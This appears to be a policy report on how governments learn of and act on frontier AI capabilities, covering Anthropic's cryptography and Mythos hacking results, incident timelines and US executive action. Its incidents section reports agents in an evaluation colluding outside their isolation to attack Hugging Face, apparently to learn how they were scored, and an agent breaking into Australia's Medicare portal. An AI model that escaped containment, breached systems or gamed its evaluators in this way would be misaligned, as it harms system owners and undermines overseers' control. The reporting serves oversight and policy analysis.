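Most officials, including those of rival governments, learn of a capability when the company announces it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) described two advances that the company's researchers had made with Claude Mythos Preview. One was a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The other was an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering as a standard.

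Anthropic estimated that the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK had fallen from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering keys for the larger versions remained impractical. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model took about 60 hours to produce the result and that Anthropic announced it on NIST's forum the same day, so NIST's specialists may have heard no earlier than anyone else.

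Neither attack affected any system in use, but this became less clear as the news spread. OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, lists HAWK among "widely used encryption standards", though it was only a candidate. The entry is labelled "AI generated". An official who read it without checking Anthropic's post would have misjudged the danger.

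Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November caused much more confusion, though they are unrelated to the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning two days later. A US official said so at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, and OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed it on 5 December. The papers concern the new post-quantum methods, while the NSA's warning concerned cryptography that organisations should be replacing. Someone who confused the two might delay the replacement the NSA was urging.

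Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM (for agreeing on secret keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures), depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers think these problems are too hard even for quantum computers. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum algorithm for which the number of operations grows more slowly with key size than it does for earlier methods. The algorithm would therefore be faster for enormous keys, but for the keys people use it is far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who helped review the work, says in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs.

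Anthropic said in its announcement that the result had somewhat reduced its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes the two standards efficient. The other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without that structure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) includes the full announcement.

Before making this work public, Anthropic gave drafts to the US government and some outside cryptographers, and word reached more researchers after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). On 26 November, *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic social media post followed, then a website on which a new panel of eminent cryptographers promised a statement (Knodel, *How to Respond*, 2026). When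 the papers came out, the panel found that they posed no practical danger to current standards.

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an early copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders to reassure people. His complaint is fair because, although Anthropic was right to have others check the mathematics first, it could have said earlier that no system in use was in danger. In the meantime, an official who didn't know any of the cryptographers had little information except rumours.

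Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, are another source of public information. A government can run one on any model that is on sale without asking the developer for special access. But it can't test a model that the developer is holding back, and officials still have to work out what a score means for security. During 2026, AI companies showed that their models could solve very hard mathematical problems, and AFP reports that this made people worry about encryption. The worry was justified, but a mathematics score could not have shown officials which codes, if any, were at risk.

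A company chooses when to publish its results, and those results may describe an old model. Anthropic's July results came from a model it had announced in April. That summer, the companies were already talking privately to the NSA about newer work.

### Incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluators were scoring them.

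Officials already knew that models could attack computer networks, because Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. In July they learned that hundreds of agents could cooperate in an attack that nobody had ordered, and that a leading developer could fail to contain its own test. This was awkward for governments that relied on such tests for warning, because the test itself had caused harm. It also meant that officials could not assume an unreleased model was harmless to outsiders.

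The NCSC responded on 5 August with a statement about incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

An incident is more persuasive than a test score because nobody can dismiss it as an artificial exercise. But it is a poor guide to what else a model can do, because officials see only the abilities that caused trouble and that somebody noticed. A spy who used a new mathematical method to read stored messages would leave no sign on the victim's computers, so the capabilities behind the NSA's December warning might never have produced a visible incident. A victim may also notice a break-in without realising that an AI system was responsible.

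A company can sometimes choose when to report an accident involving its AI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Governments may also hear of an incident quickly but wait longer for an explanation. Until METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack in August, officials knew that agents had broken in but had much less idea why.

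### Intelligence collection

Analysts studying a foreign rival's AI developers usually start with what is hard to hide, such as large buildings, electricity use and chip purchases.

Analysts can use a data centre's power draw to estimate a rough upper limit on how much AI training it could have done. Suppose satellite photographs and grid records show a new data centre drawing 100 megawatts. If each AI chip needs about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the building holds roughly 60,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site can do a little under 2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months.

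But the owner might have used that capacity for many small models or for serving customers, and the developer might have rented more chips in another country. Researchers also keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation, as DeepSeek's researchers did.

Hiring and publications reveal more about a developer's intentions. A lab that suddenly recruits number theorists may be interested in cryptography, or may want a model that is good at mathematics. Papers reveal methods, but noticing their absence, as Flerov did, works less well now because AI companies routinely keep many of their methods secret.

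None of these signs would have revealed the cryptographic discoveries of 2026. The companies needed no special building for them, and the results could probably fit in a few documents. A foreign analyst might have noticed a developer hurrying to replace its own encryption, but this would have been hard to interpret because in March, Sabin writes, Google had already brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029 as part of the general preparation for quantum computers.

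Outsiders cannot easily judge how much secret intelligence adds to public information about AI capabilities. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI hacking abilities would be widely available within months. CyberScoop observed that the agencies cited no secret sources. They may have had some, but a careful reader of AI companies' announcements could have reached much the same conclusion.

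Some intelligence about rivals probably comes from domestic companies. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory about Chinese firms distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. American developers can look for signs of distillation in their records of who uses their models and how. These records show what Chinese firms are trying to copy, but little about what they have developed themselves.

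A spy inside a lab, or a hacker in its network, could find out far more than the lab discloses. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, says that security assessments put the American labs OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Companies at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by the most capable states. A state that stole a model's weights could run the model without safeguards and test it for as long as it liked, so it might learn more than an allied government that had only the developer's summary.

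The agency that collected the intelligence then decides who else may know. It often tells very few people because a warning can expose the source, as Eisenhower found with the U-2 photographs.

In December, rival governments learned from the NSA's warning, without any spying, that cryptography in current use has unpublished weaknesses and that AI had helped to find them. Soviet physicists had a similar advantage in the 1940s, when they knew that an atomic bomb could work. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their methods secret, but the government could not tell thousands of organisations to hurry without also telling its adversaries that there were weaknesses to look for.

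## How far behind are governments, and why?

A government acts on an AI capability only after several earlier steps. First, a model gains the capability, whether or not anyone notices. The developer then recognises it and tells an agency, whose specialists work out what it means. Finally, senior officials grasp why it matters, and the institution acts. The awareness lag is the time from when the model gains the capability until senior officials grasp why it matters, and the response lag is the time from then until the institution acts.

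Outsiders can usually date a government's action, because governments announce most of their orders, warnings and laws. They can sometimes date when a developer told an agency, if either side publishes its correspondence. It is much harder to find out when a model first had an ability. The end of training is a reasonable substitute, but developers seldom disclose it, and a model may gain the ability weeks earlier. Nobody records when a minister understood something, so historians can at best find out when the minister's office received the memo.

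### The Medicare breach

One case from 2026 has dates for nearly every stage. On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. The remaining dates come from two earlier news reports, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

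| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and inform the national cyber security centre | 88 |
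| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office knew about the breach. The company took up to 54 days to find it, during a review of billions of past agent runs, and about another month to report it. It sent the report to a public inbox for tip-offs about security flaws, where nobody read it for a day and a half.

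The Australian government also missed the breach of its own systems. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would look into why. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The directorate didn't know then that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government server five weeks earlier. OpenAI may not have known either.

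The stages can also happen out of order. Services Australia was already securing the portal on 14 September, before it had confirmed the flaw and before the prime minister's office had heard of it. In the Hugging Face case, the authorities seem to have known before the developer did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed its agent's hacking only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

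The Medicare breach did little damage. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence". The breach is also only one case, and it is unusually well documented because server records show when a break-in happened. A model's new mathematical ability leaves no such timestamp, so nobody can say whether 92 days is long or short by the standards of other capabilities.

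### Internal and public models

Even an official who reads every announcement the day it appears will be behind, because developers use their best models internally before releasing them. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as "far more powerful" than the public ones. The sources are anonymous and gave no scores, and many were worried about safety, which may have inclined them to stress the models' strength. But some of these models' capabilities are already public. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

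METR gives firmer dates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it studied the company's internal data over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4.

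Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety documentation, that it is a variant of Model 3. The public therefore first saw a version of Model 3 between 40 and 100 days after its training ended, and by then Anthropic already had Model 4. Mowshowitz considers Models 3 and 4 reasonably close in ability, which doesn't fit well with the description "far more powerful". Mills's sources may have been talking about OpenAI's models, or about newer ones than METR saw. There is good evidence that a gap exists, but not of how large it is.

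Officials who can see only public models may also misjudge how fast AI is improving. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The internal models' scores rule that out. The result also surprised people who study AI companies full-time. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 percent this year. Officials with less time to follow the field are even more likely to misjudge the pace.

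### What a two-month delay misses

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a rough idea of how much AI changes during a lag. It combines the results of 41 benchmarks into a single scale, because no one benchmark can track progress for long. A benchmark is only useful for comparing models between the point where they get nearly every question wrong and the point where they get nearly every question right.

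Epoch uses item response theory, a method that educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates the capability of each model, C, and for each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. In the standard form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

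A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A model five points more capable should score about 92% if the benchmark's slope is 0.5, but only about 62% if the slope is 0.1.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an official who is 60 days behind has missed a rise of about 2.3 points, and one who is four months behind has missed about 4.7. The four-month figure is close to the 5-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record of 174 in November 2026.

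By this measure, a two-month lag is fairly small. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so 60 days of average progress is less than the uncertainty in that one score. But progress is uneven. The top score among reasoning models rose by only about two points between December 2024 and the end of March 2025, and then o3 raised it by more than two points in 16 days.

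The gap would be larger if METR is right about the acceleration. If the whole frontier were moving 1.9 times as fast, an official 60 days behind would have missed about 4.4 points. This estimate is rough because METR looked at one company's models and used Anthropic's own version of the index.

None of this directly measures danger. Epoch AI calls a score by itself "an abstract number". A model can gain points by getting better at mathematics without getting better at hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index that includes cybersecurity benchmarks the general index leaves out.

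How dangerous a model is also depends on what its developer lets people do with it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so a malicious user could do more harm with it. A few points can also matter a great deal if they carry a model over a threshold, as when OpenAI's models went from never beating UK AISI's hardest test network to always beating it. Someone unaware of a 4.7-point gain may therefore have missed anything from an unimportant improvement to a model that can take over a company's network.

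### What officials know and what they can use

Evidence about what officials understand comes mostly from interviews. The New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts for a September 2026 report, which also ran in The Indian Express as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. It concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking, and gave limited technical know-how as one of several reasons. Interviews are better evidence than anecdotes about senators who struggle to use their phones, but they can't show how many legislators could explain what a frontier model does. People who work on AI policy are also likely to think that governments neglect it.

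Even officials who use AI may not notice how much it has improved. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) observes that the biggest advances of 2025 were in coding agents, which few policymakers use. An official who asked a chatbot everyday questions in January and again in December might have seen little difference. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a handful of large agencies account for most federal AI use, so many American officials may have little experience with AI of any kind.

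An agency can also know about a model without being able to use it. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed CISA on what Mythos Preview could do, but Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with access to the model. The NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Power companies and banks ask CISA which security problems to fix first. CISA could tell them that a powerful new model existed, but it couldn't run the model on the software they use to find out which of them were vulnerable.

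Two sources told Axios about this, and CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. It isn't clear whether Anthropic turned CISA down or CISA was slow to ask. The national cyber director was negotiating wider access for civilian agencies at the time.

On 22 June the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries jointly warned about frontier AI, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They did not say exactly what would happen in those months. CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, took them to mean that models capable of overwhelming governments' and businesses' defences were still to come. If so, the warning was arguably already out of date, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview more than ten weeks earlier. A former intelligence official writing in The Cipher Brief took them to mean that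 such models would soon be broadly available, which makes more sense.

The Five Eyes cyber agencies had issued joint public warnings several times before, for example about Russian state hackers in 2022, though the same writer could not recall any. The June statement shows only that the agencies were ready to speak publicly by late June, not when they found out, since the NSA had already been using Mythos for about two months.

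### Why it takes so long

Government agencies are short of people who can evaluate AI models. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. CAISI has changed its name twice, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), but still has only a small budget. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but did not appoint the scientific panel that advises on frontier models until June 2026, according to *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026).

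The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2026 that agencies had trouble recruiting specialists who could evaluate contractors' AI proposals. *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026) infers from this that agencies may be buying systems they can't assess themselves. Agencies that do so have to rely on the seller's description.

Security clearances make the shortage worse. American agencies generally grant them only to citizens, and many researchers at frontier labs are foreign nationals. Clearances also restrict who can read test results. Under the executive order of 2 June, officials test models' hacking abilities in classified settings, so a state water regulator may learn that a model has been labelled dangerous but not what it did in the tests.

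Old procedures and equipment also slow agencies down. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that AI tools for tasks like fraud detection will make agencies only a little more efficient as long as the agencies still require approvals from several offices and rely on ageing computer systems and paper documents. The same obstacles presumably delay agencies that want to buy a model to study it. The auditors also found that agencies had no systematic way to share what they learned about buying AI, so each may repeat the others' work.

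AI companies keep some details of their progress from nearly everyone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, said the public one understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic then had METR leave some of the evidence out of METR's own report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that policymakers find it hard to see from outside how fast AI is progressing. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

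McCandlish has a point that a less careful company could use such details if they were published. But neither reason prevents Anthropic from giving the full evidence to a government in confidence, and it may have done so.

Past false alarms probably play some part too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview seven years later, officials who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to wonder whether this was another false alarm. The scare over lattice cryptography in November 2026 probably made the next warning less credible too. But it is hard to tell how much officials' doubts come from experience. Parekh reports that Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax" and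 also says that regulation would help China. Someone who opposes regulation for that reason could dismiss warnings even if there had been no false alarms.

### Slow to learn or slow to act?

Bailey calls the American difficulty "fundamentally an information problem", which suggests that governments would do better if they learned of AI capabilities sooner. Ball and a co-author, an adviser to a president of the other party, complain instead in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026) that Washington "lacks urgency".

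In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects on society as a whole will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. If the same is true of governments, an official who heard about every new model on the day it finished training would still take a long time to act on it.

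A good deal of evidence supports them. On the day in April when Anthropic warned about Mythos, two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later it had made no progress. In early September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, gathered senior officials to discuss AI. They were left asking whether tougher rules would do economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow. More information about models would not have answered that. The Five Eyes agencies told companies to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can log in, while admitting that "these actions are not new". A company that had followed the standard advice of five years earlier would already have done most of them.

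More information might be wasted. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that if agencies' incentives stay the same, greater capacity may just help them produce better-looking justifications for their decisions. Broughel is writing about agencies that use AI in their own work, but the worry applies equally to an agency that gets a weekly briefing from Anthropic.

In the Medicare case, by contrast, most of the delay came before Services Australia could have known about the flaw. Once the agency had read the email, it confirmed the flaw in four days, including a weekend. However, the job was small and nobody was lobbying against it.

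Which delay matters more depends on what the government needs to do. Suppose a new model can break into the control systems that water companies use, and foreign hackers will have a similar model in six months. The regulator hears about it after two months, and the companies need another twelve to replace their equipment, so they are exposed for eight months. Exposure would fall to six months if the developer told the regulator on the first day, and to two if the companies replaced the equipment in half the time. For work like this, Kapoor and colleagues are right that slow organisations are the bigger problem.

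It can take a government only days to order a company to hold back a model, but the order achieves much less once the model is in use, and nothing if the weights are already public. A government that wants this option has to hear about the model before its release, however efficient it is afterwards.

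## What did the US government do after Claude Mythos?

The US government had an unusually good chance to act early when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, because the model was not on general sale. Over the next twelve weeks the administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, set up a voluntary scheme for testing such models and then used export law to restrict two of them.

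| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 17 April | 10 | Anthropic's chief executive meets senior officials at the White House |
| 5 May | 28 | CAISI signs testing agreements with three more companies |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
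| 12 June | 66 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | 80 | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | 84 | The department lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### What Mythos could do

To break into a computer, a hacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the machine or take control of it. Earlier AI models could find flaws but seldom managed to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a month of tests at Anthropic in which Mythos Preview did both. The researchers gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security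 flaw. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

The clearest comparison with an older model involved the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla then repaired. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to exploit those flaws in the old version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none.

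Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system and had a working exploit the next morning. That was probably the most worrying result for a government, because a shortage of skilled people had always limited the number of serious attackers.

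Outsiders could check little of this in April. Software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the rest until they were fixed. It published cryptographic hashes of some findings so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

Better evidence came from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update which reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

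Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that 6,202 of them were serious. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. They would eventually fix more, since most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But because repairs were slow, a government worried about Mythos had to think about who would do them as well as who could use the model.

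### How new was it?

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). He complained mainly that reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. But he accepted that the model wrote effective exploits without human help, and he thought the people who were panicking were right about the problem, though nobody could be sure of the timing.

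Four days later, Schneier and David Lie made a more specific criticism in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model reported flaws in code that was fine, and if a model raises thousands of false alarms, many skilled people still have to sort through them. The May figures partly address this, since only about 9% of the reports that people checked were false. However, in the April tests, a copy of the model had filtered out weak reports before anyone saw them. If Anthropic did the same in its larger scan, the error rate before filtering was higher than 9%.

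The main technical challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos had used to gain complete control of a machine. One of these models costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

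The test was much easier than the one Mythos had passed, because Fort had already picked out the right function from a huge amount of code. Fort acknowledged this and reported a second weakness, which a reader had pointed out. When Fort showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one recognised every time that it was safe, and three reported a flaw every time. AISLE's *System Over Model* later partly answered the objection that the test was easier. It describes a tool that searched the whole codebase with similarly small models and found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone pointing to it.

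A penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems) collected the replies in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Semgrep, another security company, gave open and frontier models, including Opus 4.6, the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos took full control with 16 to 18 of 41 known flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with one or two. The essay also points out that AISLE has a commercial interest in the argument and that Schneier appears to advise the company.

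One result supports the sceptics. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received a Mythos scan that found a single minor flaw. He called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But other AI tools had already searched cURL thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find, and the Firefox result is evidence against the sceptics.

Mythos seems to have been well ahead of other models at building exploits. It was less exceptional at finding flaws, which cheaper models could often do with a good system around them, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched it at general hacking. So the government could slow the spread of exploit-building by restricting Mythos, but it could do little about the spread of flaw-finding.

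### From the announcement to the executive order

Some officials could have heard about Mythos before 7 April. Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give the government's testers access to major new models before release. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that the company also accidentally revealed the model's existence about two weeks before the announcement, in a leaked draft blog post that called it a "step change". Neither the agreement nor the leak shows when a senior official understood what the model could do, so the awareness lag may have been anything from nothing to several weeks.

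By 16 April several agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. They were unsure because the Pentagon, in a separate dispute, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, civilian departments such as Energy and the Treasury could use Mythos to find out where power companies and banks were vulnerable. One official agreed that the government should evaluate every new model, but accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to make friends in Washington.

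The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and decide how much of what he said to believe (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*). The White House called the meeting "introductory" and "productive" but announced no policy as a result.

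Officials then began to discuss rules. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director met separately with technology and security companies and with trade groups. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, citing the New York Times and its own sources, reports that by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. Even this was a large change for Trump, who on his first day in office had cancelled President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to report the results of their safety tests.

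On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it had first made such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the new administration. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the new agreements cover evaluation before and after a model's release. The agreements added the main American developers that had been missing, but all five companies take part voluntarily.

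An early draft of Trump's executive order on AI asked developers to submit their models to the government for 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump abandoned that draft in May. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order has two main parts. One sets up a way for the government to examine powerful models before release, and the other tries to get software repaired faster.

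Under the first part of the order, several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what score should count as dangerous. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, designates a model above that threshold as a "covered frontier model". The order's text gives no score or definition.

Suppose a company is finishing a new model in September. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA decides that it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These could include power companies or banks that will use the model to repair their own systems. The public might not get the model until weeks or months after this limited release.

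The company can decline at any stage. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or any other permission before release. It covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was very good at designing dangerous biological viruses but poor at hacking.

The Treasury had 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and others. AI companies and operators of important infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep organisations from searching the same software separately, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. CISA was to help smaller bodies, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

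The clearinghouse addresses a real problem, since maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Better coordination would spare them duplicate reports, but it would not increase the hours they have to work, and the order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the following year's budget. It also warns that the testing scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer refuses to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if the review is too short.

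### The 12 June directive

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

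Anthropic had changed its position quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release, the company's view was that no existing safeguards were sufficient. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still said that the company had yet to develop the safeguards it would need for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days later. It had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before, and it reports that it and others, including the US government and UK AISI, spent thousands of hours trying to get around them.

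In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. This applied to foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

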